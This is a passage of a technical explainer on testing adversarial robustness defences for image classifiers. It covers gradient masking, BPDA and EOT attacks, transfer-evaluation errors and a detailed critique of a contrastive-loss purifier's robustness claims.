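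The defence seems to have raised robust accuracy from 0% to about 30%, although it contains no information about cats or dogs. It would restore practically nothing against an attacker who uses the full budget, because −0.23 is more than eleven typical shifts below zero.

The easier test also misses images that $g$ would classify correctly until the purifier $f$ alters them, because it searches only for images that fool $g$ on its own. An attacker who knows about $f$ can submit such images. For one defence, Croce and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 34.5% when they ran 20-step PGD on the static model and 9.5% when they ran it on the defence itself.

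### Gradient masking

To run PGD on $h$, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image that goes into the purifier. The chain rule splits this gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_x L(g(f(x)), y) = J_f(x)^{\top} \, \nabla_z L(g(z), y)\big|_{z = f(x)}$$

The factor on the right is the classifier's ordinary input gradient, taken at the purified image $z$. The Jacobian $J_f(x)$ is a matrix that gives how much each pixel of the purifier's output changes when each input pixel changes. If this matrix is zero, wrong or very noisy, PGD stalls or moves in unhelpful directions. The tester then records a high accuracy even though adversarial examples still exist within the budget, a failure called gradient masking.

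Suppose a purifier rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters its rounded value, so $J_f$ is zero and PGD has no gradient to follow. The measured robust accuracy then equals the clean accuracy.

But an attacker can ignore the zero gradient that rounding produces and move each pixel by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the static model's score. If the pixel values are spread evenly over the range, about 31% cross a rounding threshold and jump by 0.1. The average change per pixel is therefore still 0.031, and the cat's score still falls by about 0.63, as it would without rounding.

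Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by a defence's design, and they describe three types. Shattered gradients come from numerical instability or from steps that have no useful derivative, such as rounding and JPEG compression. Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence, so the gradient of one run may be a poor guide to the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long loops, because differentiating through hundreds of steps multiplies hundreds of matrices, and the product can shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large. A purifier that works in many small random steps can have both stochastic gradients and vanishing or exploding ones.

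They also list signs that should make a tester suspicious:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM does more damage than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited, although the attacker could then turn every image into the same grey square.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed.
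- A larger budget does not lower accuracy.

Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, showed one of these symptoms in its designers' own results. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes six ones followed by four zeros. With adversarial training added, the defended network kept 80% accuracy under the designers' white-box attack, but adversarial images transferred from another adversarially trained model reduced its accuracy to 67%. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, checks for this kind of gap between white-box and black-box results before its main attacks, using a threshold of 0.15.

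### BPDA: a stand-in for the missing derivative

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) replaces the unusable Jacobian with a usable one. A purifier is supposed to return an image close to the one it received, so $f(x) \approx x$. The simplest version of BPDA therefore treats the purifier's derivative as the derivative of a function that returns its input unchanged:

$$\nabla_x L(g(f(x)), y) \approx \nabla_z L(g(z), y)\big|_{z = f(x)}$$

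Within PGD, each step works like this:

1. Run the current image $x^t$ through the real purifier to get $z^t = f(x^t)$, and run $z^t$ through the classifier.
2. Back-propagate the loss through the classifier as far as $z^t$.
3. Use the result as if it were the gradient with respect to $x^t$.
4. Move $x^t$ in the direction of the sign, project it back into the budget, and return to the real purifier with the new image.

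The approximation needs some justification, because two functions can have similar values and very different derivatives. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, but over a distance of several tenths it rises, on average, as fast as its input. BPDA uses this average slope in place of the local one. For the linear classifier, BPDA gives exactly the attack on the rounded cat described above. In general, each step is slightly wrong, and Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with true gradients.

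When the defence does not return something close to its input, the attacker needs a different stand-in. Each digit of a thermometer code jumps from 0 to 1 when the pixel value $x$ passes a threshold $k/l$, where $l$ is the number of levels. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding forwards, and on the backward pass replaced the jump with a ramp:

$$\hat{\tau}_k(x) = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1\big)$$

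This lowered the encoded network's accuracy from 50% to 0% at a budget of 0.031. The adversarially trained version's accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, below the roughly 50% that the same training gives without the encoding. The designers had trained it against an attack that the encoding weakened, so the network had not learned to resist a strong one.

Using the stand-in only on the backward pass matters. When Athalye and colleagues also used it on the forward pass, the attack was either completely ineffective or many times less effective, depending on the defence, because it was finding adversarial examples for the system with the stand-in instead of the real one.

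Croce and colleagues warn that BPDA can be a weak attack when purification takes many steps, because a stand-in that skips over the purifier ignores everything the purifier does to the gradient. One remedy they used was to average the classifier's gradients from every intermediate image, which pushes the whole path of purification towards a wrong answer.

### EOT: averaging over a random defence

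For a randomised purifier $f_r$, where $r$ stands for the random numbers it draws, the white-box attacker usually knows how the defence draws $r$ but not the values it will draw next time. The attacker therefore looks for a perturbation that raises the loss on average. Expectation over transformation (EOT) estimates the gradient of that average by running the defence $n$ times:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(g(f_r(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(g(f_r(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(g(f_{r_i}(x)), y)$$

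At each PGD step, the attacker draws $n$ fresh sets of random numbers, purifies the same image with each, back-propagates through each run, and averages the $n$ gradients before taking the sign. If the purifier is also hard to differentiate, the attacker can use BPDA to approximate each gradient.

The cat classifier shows how much averaging can help an attacker. Suppose the defence adds noise to each component of the gradient, with a standard deviation four times the component's true size. A single run then gives the correct sign for about 60% of the pixels. When the attacker takes one step using those signs, most of the changes cancel, and the score falls only from +0.40 to +0.28. Averaging 25 runs cuts the noise to a fifth and gives the correct sign for about 89% of the pixels. One step from the same starting score then lowers it to −0.10, and the classifier labels the image "dog".

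A randomised defence from 2018 resized each ImageNet picture to a random size and placed it at a random position on a larger blank canvas, with about 12,500 possible combinations of size and position. Its designers attacked a small, fixed set of these combinations and measured an accuracy of 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". EOT needs only a modest random sample of combinations at each step to get a good enough estimate. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce the accuracy to 0.0%, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

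That strict way of counting avoids overstating how often attacks succeed. Suppose a random defence misclassifies an image in 5% of runs whatever the attacker does. A tester who checks the answer once after each of 100 attack steps and stops at the first mistake has an over 99% chance of recording a false success.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, separate the search for an adversarial image from the final test of whether it fools the defence. They save the attacked images, purify each one 50 more times with new random numbers, and take the class with the highest average score. When they rechecked an earlier attack on diffusion purifiers this way, the defence's accuracy was 61.6%, compared with the 46.9% that the attack's designers reported.

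### Exact gradients through long loops

An attacker can sometimes avoid differentiating through a loop. If the purifier leaves the outputs of a differentiable function $k(u)$ unchanged, so that $f(k(u)) = k(u)$, the attacker can search over $u$ instead of pixels. The defence's output is then $g(k(u))$, so the attacker can compute the gradient without the purifier. Athalye and colleagues call this reparameterisation. It suits purifiers that move an image to the nearest point on a fixed surface, because points already on the surface should not move.

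Most long purifiers have no such shortcut, and memory has often been the obstacle to computing their exact gradients. Standard back-propagation stores the intermediate values of every layer until the backward pass reaches them, so a purifier that runs a large network at each of 1,000 steps needs about 1,000 times the memory of a single step. In Du and colleagues' test on one CIFAR-10 image, standard back-propagation filled the graphics card's memory after 150 steps, while the defence they wanted to attack used 1,500. Testers had therefore attacked shortened versions of such defences or used approximations such as BPDA.

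MEFA uses gradient checkpointing, which stores little and recomputes the rest. Let $z_0 = x$ be the input and let each purification step compute

$$z_{t+1} = D(z_t, \xi_t)$$

where $\xi_t$ is the random noise for that step. The attack runs as follows:

1. Run all the purification steps forwards. Save each image $z_t$ and its noise $\xi_t$ in the computer's main memory, and discard everything the network computed in between.
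2. Classify the final image and find the gradient of the loss with respect to it.
3. Load the image and noise from the step before, recompute that single step, and back-propagate through it:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{t+1}} \, \frac{\partial D(z_t, \xi_t)}{\partial z_t}$$

4. Discard the recomputed values and repeat step 3 until the gradient reaches $z_0$.

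Because the noise is the same on both passes, the result is the exact gradient of that run, apart from rounding errors. The graphics card holds only one step at a time, so the memory it needs does not grow with the length of the loop. The saved images do accumulate, but 1,500 CIFAR-10 images, at 3,072 numbers each, take up less than 20 megabytes. Every step runs twice for each gradient, and Du and colleagues measured about double the running time. EOT then multiplies the running time again, by 20 in their experiments. An attack of 100 PGD steps can take several days against the slowest defences.

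Checkpointing is an established technique for training deep networks, and earlier attacks on purifiers had also used it. Du and colleagues say they fixed faults in those implementations and added the separate check on the attacked images. Apparent robust accuracy can be much lower under exact gradients than under BPDA. On the same 510 CIFAR-10 images, one diffusion purifier scored 86.1% under BPDA with EOT and 41.8% under exact gradients with EOT.

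An exact gradient can still be of little use to an attack, because checkpointing doesn't prevent gradients from vanishing, exploding or changing abruptly. Du and colleagues retrained one of their purifiers with a smoother activation function for the full-gradient attack, and they leave purifiers with non-smooth activations to future work. The exact-gradient result for that defence therefore applies to a close variant of the published system.

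### Transfer and decision-based attacks

Some attacks need no gradient from the defence, which makes them a useful check on the ones that do. For a transfer attack on a purification defence, the surrogate can be the static model, an unrelated robust classifier, or a copy of the defence with fewer purification steps. If the transferred images do more damage than a white-box attack on the defence, the white-box attack isn't working properly. Transferred images that do little damage are much weaker evidence, because the surrogate may only have been a poor match.

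A decision-based attack uses only the labels that the defence returns, so broken gradients and misleading class scores don't affect it. It is therefore good at exposing defences that make the classifier more confident without changing its answers. Croce and colleagues tested one such defence, which had a reported robust accuracy of 79.2%, using a decision-based attack called RayS with 10,000 queries. They measured a robust accuracy of 66.6%, the same as for the static model without the defence.

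Score-based attacks such as Square Attack are less suited to this task because they depend on small differences in the class scores. When the classifier is almost certain of every prediction, these differences can be too small to distinguish from numerical error.

Each query in a decision-based attack yields only one label, so a white-box attack with good gradients usually finds more adversarial examples. Querying a slow purifier also takes a long time. If purification takes 400 times as long as classification, 10,000 queries about a single image take about as long as classifying four million images with the static model. A randomised defence adds another difficulty, because its label for the same image may change between queries.

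### An error that turns an attack into a test on clean images

A software default can make the results of a transfer attack badly misleading. AutoAttack measures the robustness of the model it attacks, so it only has to find which images it can get misclassified. By default, it returns the original, unperturbed image when none of its four attacks succeeds or when the model already misclassifies the original. This does not affect the result for the model under attack, but if the tester then gives AutoAttack's output to a different model, some of those images may be unperturbed.

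A 2021 defence by Kang and colleagues illustrates the problem. It places a neural ODE, a layer that finds its output by solving a differential equation, after the feature extractor of an adversarially trained classifier. They chose an equation whose solutions settle at stable points, in the hope that features slightly shifted by an attacker would move back. Part of their evidence came from running AutoAttack on the static model and testing the full defence on the resulting adversarial examples.

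Croce and colleagues repeated this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and then did it properly:

| Budget | Static model, AutoAttack | Defence, AutoAttack output transferred | Defence, properly transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

At 8/255, AutoAttack fails on about 539 of the 1,000 images. RobustBench lists a static model of this type with a clean accuracy of 84.9%, so the model probably gets another 150 or so wrong before any attack. The supposedly adversarial set would then contain about 690 unperturbed images and only about 310 perturbed ones.

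A layer that did nothing would still score 53.9% on this set, the same as the static model. The test is unfair because a layer that changes anything is far more likely to raise this score than to lower it. On the 539 images where the attack failed, the defence only has to classify clean images that the static model already gets right. The test cannot detect whether the new layer makes some of these easier to attack. On the 310 perturbed images, AutoAttack does not try to increase the model's confidence in a wrong answer once it has found one. Many of these images may therefore lie just across the boundary, where a slight change to the features can restore the correct label. The test counts these repairs but misses most of the damage, so the defence appears to gain seven points.

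To test the defence properly, Croce and colleagues used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and is part of AutoAttack. They ran it on the static model for 100 steps from every clean image, using three different loss functions. They kept the images with the highest loss, whether or not these fooled the static model, and counted the defence as beaten if any version of an image fooled it. Under this test, the defence's seven-point gain became a 1.7-point loss.

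RobustBench lists a larger version of the same defence. This version's accuracy is 71.28% under AutoAttack alone but falls to 64.20% when transferred APGD images are added, below the 66.56% of the static model it contains.

The same default affected two other defences in Croce and colleagues' study. In both cases AutoAttack seemed weaker than PGD, which is suspicious because AutoAttack includes versions of PGD.

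### What retesting has found

Athalye and colleagues retested nine defences accepted at the ICLR conference in 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks completely defeated six of these under the threat models their designers had chosen, and partly defeated the seventh. The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training. One was Mądry and colleagues' method, and the other claimed only about 16% accuracy at half the usual budget.

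After this, many more researchers tested their defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that almost no new defences were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They then circumvented all thirteen defences they had selected from leading conferences, although almost all of these had passed an adaptive test. Under the new attacks, most were no more accurate than a baseline model without the defence. Before publishing, they offered the designers their code or adversarial examples, and every group agreed that the attacks worked except one that did not reply.

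Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, whereas Athalye's team had needed new ones. They attributed the earlier failures to how designers had tested their defences. Designers had often reused an attack that broke a previous defence without considering how to adapt it to their own. Others had added terms to the attacker's loss to account for each component of the defence, which made the loss harder to optimise. Some had chosen a loss that could rise without bringing the image closer to misclassification, so even a perfect optimiser would have failed.

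The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They targeted the whole defence, or the one or two components on which it depended, using a loss whose higher values always meant a stronger attack. No single method worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated.

In 2022, Croce and colleagues tested nine defences that do extra computation for each test input, most of them by running an optimisation while classifying. Some purify the input, while others adjust the classifier's parameters or internal activations. Seven use an auxiliary network and three use randomness. The tests used CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, except for one defence whose strongest claim was at 2/255. The attacker knew the whole system apart from the state of its random number generator. They also tested the static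 model without each defence, which separates what purification adds from what adversarial training had already achieved.

All nine papers had overstated their robust accuracy, four of them by more than half. Five of the defences were added to an adversarially trained classifier. None of them made it more robust, and four made it less robust. The other four defences were added to models with little or no robustness. They raised robust accuracy by 4 to 34 points, but the best reached only 33.7%, well below a good adversarially trained network. Classification took 2 to 518 times as long as with the static model alone, and at least 40 times as long for six of the nine defences.

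Three of the four weakened models lost only one or two points, which is ten or twenty images in a sample of 1,000. The evidence that these defences did not help is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did harm. However, both figures in each comparison are upper bounds, and the bound for an unusual, slow defence is likely to be looser. Better attacks would probably widen the gap.

Croce and colleagues recommend starting with transfer attacks from several models, using the high-loss images that failed as well as the images that succeeded. Black-box attacks then test whether the defence is more robust than its static model. The third step is a strong gradient attack on the full defence, with several BPDA approximations where necessary and either EOT or a fixed random seed if the defence is random. The last step is an attack written for the particular defence. If it does less damage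 than the generic attacks, as happened in two of the original papers, it is flawed.

They also suggest that the slowness of these defences might be useful, because extra work for the defender might force even more work on the attacker. Athalye and colleagues had rejected this kind of argument, on the grounds that a defence that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust. That is correct for robust accuracy, which depends on whether an adversarial example exists and not on how hard it is to find. A real attacker does have limited money and time, but a defender who relies on this is making a different claim and should state how much of each an attack would take.

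### The level a purifier has to beat

The best static model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Mądry and colleagues' network has 44.04% and 87.14% on the same leaderboard. Much of the progress came with larger networks and far more training data. The leading model used 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The newest entries date from 2024, so the leaderboard may be missing stronger models.

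Some lists give a higher record. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks a network with 75.28% under AutoAttack as the most robust model. This network uses MeanSparse, an operator that Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) add to a classifier after adversarial training. It suppresses small variations of the internal features around their average, on the theory that an attacker needs these variations but the classifier can do without them. RobustBench also reports an APGD attack with BPDA, which lowers the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the same network without the operator. A second network with MeanSparse falls from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% without the operator. Even a small addition to a static model can therefore mask gradients enough to make AutoAttack overestimate its robustness.

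Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy, a loss that purifiers might avoid. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images, nearly six points more than the leading robust model. The robust CIFAR-10 models in the same $\ell_\infty$ category lost an average of 7.6 points relative to ordinary training of the same or a closely related architecture. A purifier that could protect an ordinary classifier without lowering its clean accuracy much would be valuable even if its robust accuracy only equalled the leading robust model's 73.7%. A purifier placed in front of an adversarially trained network has to raise that network's robust accuracy, under an attack on the whole system, to justify the extra computation.

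## Purifying an image with a contrastive loss

The term natural supervision comes from a 2021 paper by Mao and colleagues. Their purifier adjusts each image to lower a contrastive loss before the classifier processes it. This loss is low when altered copies of the same image have similar features and copies of different images do not, so the defender can compute it without knowing what the image shows.

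Mao and colleagues reasoned that adversarial training has to find one set of weights that works against every attack, while a repair at test time can be tailored to each image. They put their purifier in front of adversarially trained networks and reported that it made every one more robust. They also argued that an attacker who knew about the purifier could do no better than one who didn't.

### How an attack disturbs the contrastive loss

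Mao and colleagues made the altered copies, or views, by randomly cropping the image, enlarging each crop to the original size and randomly changing its colours. They left out blurring, which is often used with these changes, because it biased the repair towards over-smooth corrections.

To get the features, they attached a small two-layer network to an existing classifier. The small network takes the output of the layer just before the logits and turns it into a new list of numbers, $z$. They trained it with the contrastive loss on clean images only and left the classifier's weights unchanged.

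They then attacked the classifier in the usual way, by raising its classification loss. This also raised the contrastive loss of the attacked images, although the attack did not use that loss.

The two losses share almost the whole network, which probably explains much of this. A perturbation that shifts the features before the logits also shifts the small network's input. The features of the different views may diverge because the attacker fitted the perturbation to the whole picture in its original colours, and cropping and recolouring weaken it by different amounts. When Mao and colleagues compared features from different layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, those from the top layer gave the largest gain in robustness.

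The loss for an image $x$ is

$$L_s(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\left[\, y_{ij} \log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(z_i, z_k)/\tau)} \right]$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the features of two views, and $\cos$ is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The label $y_{ij}$ is 1 for a positive pair, meaning both views come from $x$, and 0 otherwise. The sum over $k$ includes the matching view and the negatives, which are views of other images. The temperature $\tau$, which Mao and colleagues set to 0.2, controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

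Suppose two views of a clean cat have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and each of two negatives has a similarity of 0.1 to the first view. (These numbers are invented.) The loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{0.9/0.2}}{e^{0.9/0.2} + 2e^{0.1/0.2}} = -\log \frac{90.0}{90.0 + 3.3} \approx 0.04$$

Now suppose an attack lowers the similarity of the two cat views to 0.5 and raises that of the negatives to 0.3:

$$-\log \frac{e^{0.5/0.2}}{e^{0.5/0.2} + 2e^{0.3/0.2}} = -\log \frac{12.2}{12.2 + 9.0} \approx 0.55$$

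The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability that a softmax over the three candidates gives to the right partner. It drops from 0.96 to 0.58. With a temperature of 1, the two losses would be 0.64 and 0.97, so the low temperature makes the gap so wide.

The repair changes pixels to bring this loss back down. Raising the similarity of the two cat views from 0.5 to 0.6, with the similarities to the negatives unchanged, would lower the loss from 0.55 to 0.37.

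However, the loss measures whether the views agree, and they can agree on a wrong answer. If a perturbation made every view of the cat resemble the same dog, the similarities could again be 0.9 and 0.1. The loss would then be 0.04, as it was for the clean picture, and the repair would have almost nothing to correct. The defence therefore relies on attackers failing to find such images, or finding them only with great difficulty.

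### The repair, step by step

The procedure is PGD with a minus sign and a loss that needs no label:

1. Take the incoming image $x'$, attacked or not, and add a little random noise.
2. Make several views of the current image, four in the published experiments, and gather views of other images as negatives.
3. Compute $L_s$ and its gradient with respect to the pixels, and take a small step that lowers the loss.
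4. Project the result back to within $\epsilon_v$ of $x'$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 40 gradient steps, then give the final image to the classifier.

One round of steps 3 and 4 is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} - \eta\, \nabla_x L_s(x^{t})\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The purifier has to treat every image this way, because the defender can't tell which ones an attacker has altered.

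Mao and colleagues set the repair budget $\epsilon_v$ to twice the attacker's budget, or 16/255 on CIFAR-10. The original image is never more than 8/255 from $x'$, so a repair budget of 8/255 would be enough to reach it. With 16/255, the repaired image can be as far as 24/255 from the original. Lawhon, Mao and Yang (2022) continued these experiments in *Using Multiple Self-Supervised Tasks Improves Model Robustness* and got the highest accuracy on attacked images with a repair budget of 8/255.

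The full repair takes a lot of computation. With four views and 40 steps, it passes 160 views forward through the network and back-propagates through each before classifying the image. Stopping early saves time, and Mao and colleagues found that even a few steps gave a noticeable gain.

### The reported gains

On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues tested six networks, all trained with some variant of adversarial training. The last three in this table also learned from extra unlabelled images. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent without and with the repair, at a budget of 8/255:

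| Static model | PGD, 200 steps | Carlini-Wagner, 200 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.02 → 57.18 | 53.72 → 56.56 | 53.16 → 60.67 |
| Robust Overfitting | 52.34 → 54.62 | 50.33 → 53.48 | 48.95 → 58.20 |
| Bag of Tricks | 56.40 → 58.47 | 54.82 → 57.35 | 54.26 → 61.70 |
| MART | 62.63 → 64.26 | 58.96 → 62.18 | 57.29 → 66.22 |
| AWP | 63.64 → 64.07 | 60.82 → 61.90 | 60.58 → 67.15 |
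| Semi-SL | 62.22 → 64.44 | 60.90 → 63.83 | 60.22 → 67.79 |

The best result, 67.79%, was the basis for a claim to first place on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for AutoAttack. Oddly, AutoAttack does more damage than the other two attacks to every static model, but less than either of them once the repair is in place.

The cause is the transfer error described in the previous section. AutoAttack returns the original image unchanged whenever it fails, and with Semi-SL it fails on about 60% of the test images, so most of the "attacked" images that reached the purifier were clean. The Carlini-Wagner column better shows how the repair affects attacked images, with gains of 1.1 to 3.2 points.

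Gains elsewhere were mostly similar in size. On CIFAR-100, the repair added between one and two and a half points against 200-step PGD. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 27.81% to 30.88% against the Carlini-Wagner attack and from 28.52% to 31.32% against 20-step PGD. The largest gain against PGD was on SVHN, where Semi-SL's accuracy rose from 55.29% to 62.12%. The repair also added about two to three points on CIFAR-10 against $\ell_2$ attacks without any retraining, which Mao and colleagues take as evidence that it can handle unfamiliar attacks. The benefit grew with the attacker's budget, reaching 14 points at the largest budgets.

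The repair raised the accuracy under attack of a network with no adversarial training from 0% to 34.4%. Since the network had no robustness of its own, the repair must have undone many of these attacks. The same architecture with adversarial training reaches about 52% against PGD without a purifier, so the repair was not a full substitute for that training.

All these attacks had a common limitation. The attacker searched for images that fool the static model, and the purifier entered only afterwards.

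### What the repair restores, and what it costs

Mao and colleagues also checked whether the repair restores an image's original features. Using the features before the logits, they measured the Euclidean distance from the clean image to the attacked image and to the repaired one. On average, the repaired image was only about 10% closer to the clean image than the attacked image was.

This average covers only images whose repaired version got the same class as the clean one. Even in these successful repairs, most of the attack's shift in the features usually remained. The repair moved the features back across a decision boundary, which is enough to recover the label. This is label recovery with very little feature recovery, so "reversible" in the paper's title overstates the result.

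The repair also changes images that nobody has attacked. Lawhon and colleagues measured both effects on a robust CIFAR-10 network, with PGD as the attack:

| Repair | Attacked images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 89.7% |
| Contrastive loss only | 65.3% | 86.6% |
| Contrastive loss, rotation and inpainting | 65.6% | 87.7% |

The contrastive repair raises accuracy by 1.4 points on attacked images and lowers it by 3.1 on clean ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if attackers have altered more than about 69% of the incoming images. It may help a system under constant attack, but it would do more harm than good in most others. This estimate also assumes that attackers don't take the purifier into account.

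Lawhon and colleagues attribute the drop in clean accuracy to over-fitting, in which the repair improves the contrastive score at the expense of everything else in the image. To counter this, they added two more tasks that need no human labels: predicting how far an image has been rotated and filling in a missing centre. This recovered about a third of the lost clean accuracy. Accuracy on attacked images rose by 0.3 points, which is smaller than the reported standard error of up to 0.4 points.

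Some of the gain on attacked images does not come from contrastive learning. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* (2022), a later paper from the same group, compared several repairs on ImageNet, including one that only adds random noise. Against PGD, the static model scored 26.5%, random noise raised this to 28.0%, and the contrastive repair raised it to 29.3%. Noise alone therefore produced more than half of the improvement, since it can correct the classification of images that lie just across a decision boundary. Mao and colleagues had made the same comparison on smaller images and also found that their repair balanced clean and robust accuracy better than noise did.

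The repair can reduce performance on clean images much more when the network has had no adversarial training. The equivariance paper also applied the contrastive repair to a standard network that labels every pixel of a street scene, and scored it by how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. Under PGD, the repair raised the score from 1.31 to 8.44 out of 100, but on clean scenes it lowered the score from 58.29 to 37.22. Street scenes are hard for contrastive learning, which works best when each picture has one main object.

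### The argument that an attacker loses either way

Mao and colleagues did consider an attacker who knows about the repair. This attacker wants the classifier to be wrong after the repair has run:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L_c\big(x + \delta + r(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

where $L_c$ is the classification loss and $r(x+\delta)$ is the correction that the repair finds. Solving this directly means running a minimisation inside every step of a maximisation. Mao and colleagues expected the gradients to be unstable, and proposed a simpler attack. If the attacked image already has a contrastive loss as low as a natural image's, the repair has nothing left to lower. So the attacker can raise the classification loss while holding the contrastive loss down:

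$$\max_{x_a} \; L_c(x_a, y) - \lambda L_s(x_a)$$

Here $x_a$ is the attacked image, still within the budget, and $\lambda$ sets the weight the attacker gives to the repair. When $\lambda = 0$, the attack is ordinary PGD.

They called the result a "lose-lose situation" for the attacker. An attacker who ignores the repair gives it a disturbed image that it can improve. An attacker who takes account of it has to spend part of the budget on the contrastive loss, leaving less for the classifier. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 50-step attacks:

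| $\lambda$ | Robust Overfitting, static | Robust Overfitting, repaired | Semi-SL, static | Semi-SL, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.40% | 54.59% | 62.30% | 64.64% |
| 1 | 55.41% | 56.75% | 65.38% | 66.72% |
| 2 | 57.81% | 58.67% | 67.87% | 68.58% |
| 4 | 60.80% | 60.81% | 70.60% | 70.55% |
| 10 | 64.58% | 63.68% | 74.42% | 73.19% |

As $\lambda$ rises, the repair helps less. By $\lambda = 4$ it has no effect on either network's accuracy, and at $\lambda = 10$ it lowers accuracy. But the attack on the classifier weakens faster than the repair does. The strongest attack on the repaired Robust Overfitting network is therefore at $\lambda = 0$, which leaves the network with 54.59% accuracy. Attacks of 500 steps gave the same pattern. Mao and colleagues concluded that ordinary PGD was the best attack available and used attacks on the static model for all their other experiments.

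The table does support part of the argument. It shows that the trade-off is real for this kind of attack, and that a number of images have both an acceptable contrastive loss and a wrong label. Lawhon and colleagues' figure for clean accuracy suggests that Semi-SL classifies about 90% of unaltered images correctly. The $\lambda = 4$ attack still lowers its accuracy to about 71%, and the repair gives no net improvement.

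The weakness is that the simpler attack never runs the repair. The derivation in the paper's supplement correctly starts with the classification loss of the repaired image, but it drops the repair from that term a few lines later and from the contrastive term by the end. The resulting attack targets the static model, with an added penalty.

Keeping the contrastive loss low is one way to defeat the repair, but the attacker doesn't need it. All that matters is where the image ends up. The cat-and-dog classifier, in which a positive score means "cat", can illustrate this with three invented attacks on the same picture:

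| Attack | Score before repair | Contrastive loss | Score after repair | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.23 | 0.55 | +0.07 | cat |
| B | +0.05 | 0.04 | +0.05 | cat |
| C | −0.10 | 0.60 | −0.15 | dog |

Attack A does the most damage to the static model, but the repair undoes that damage. Attack B does not change the contrastive loss, but it is too weak to change the model's answer. These are the two ways an attack can fail, according to Mao and colleagues. Attack C has a high contrastive loss, and when the repair lowers it, the score happens to move further towards "dog".

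An attacker using the penalised objective would never choose C, whatever the value of $\lambda$, because A has both a lower score and a lower contrastive loss. Only an attacker who checks the image after the repair can discover that C works. Real repairs sometimes push images towards a wrong class, as the lost accuracy on clean images shows.

Mao and colleagues also appealed to the more general principle that attacking several tasks at once is harder than attacking one. This principle comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), which reported that attacks became harder on two datasets as the number of target tasks grew.

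Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, tested that claim more widely, with 935 models covering combinations of eleven vision tasks. They confirmed it for $\ell_2$ attacks. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the kind in the table above, adding tasks did not reliably make a model harder to attack. For two larger architectures, 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts to attacks on one task.

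Both studies differ somewhat from this case, because their multi-task attackers wanted to make several outputs wrong together, whereas the attacker here wants to make one output wrong and keep the contrastive features intact. Still, Ghamizi and colleagues' results mean that the general principle isn't enough to support the argument, which has to depend on the $\lambda$ experiment.

### Attacking the whole defence

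Croce and colleagues ran the missing attack, using the published code and the Semi-SL network. They first reproduced the original results by transferring attacks from the static model. Accuracy was 67.0% on AutoAttack's output, close to the reported 67.79%. Under a properly transferred APGD attack it was 63.9%, almost the same as the original Carlini-Wagner figure of 63.83%. The static model without the repair scored 59.4% under the same APGD attack.

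They then attacked the purifier and classifier together, using BPDA and averaging each gradient over 16 runs (EOT):

| Test of the Semi-SL network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Static model, APGD | 59.4% |
| With repair, APGD transferred from the static model | 63.9% |
| With repair, APGD on the whole defence | 58.4% |
| With repair, fixed random seed, APGD on the whole defence | 56.4% |

The gain of 4.5 points turned into a loss of one point, too small to count as evidence of harm. Classification also took 407 times as long. The attacker in the third row did not have to trade one objective against another, and lowered accuracy 5.5 points more than the transferred attack had. Fixing the random numbers lowered it by another two points, so randomness provided some of whatever protection there was. An exact gradient through all 40 steps might lower accuracy further.

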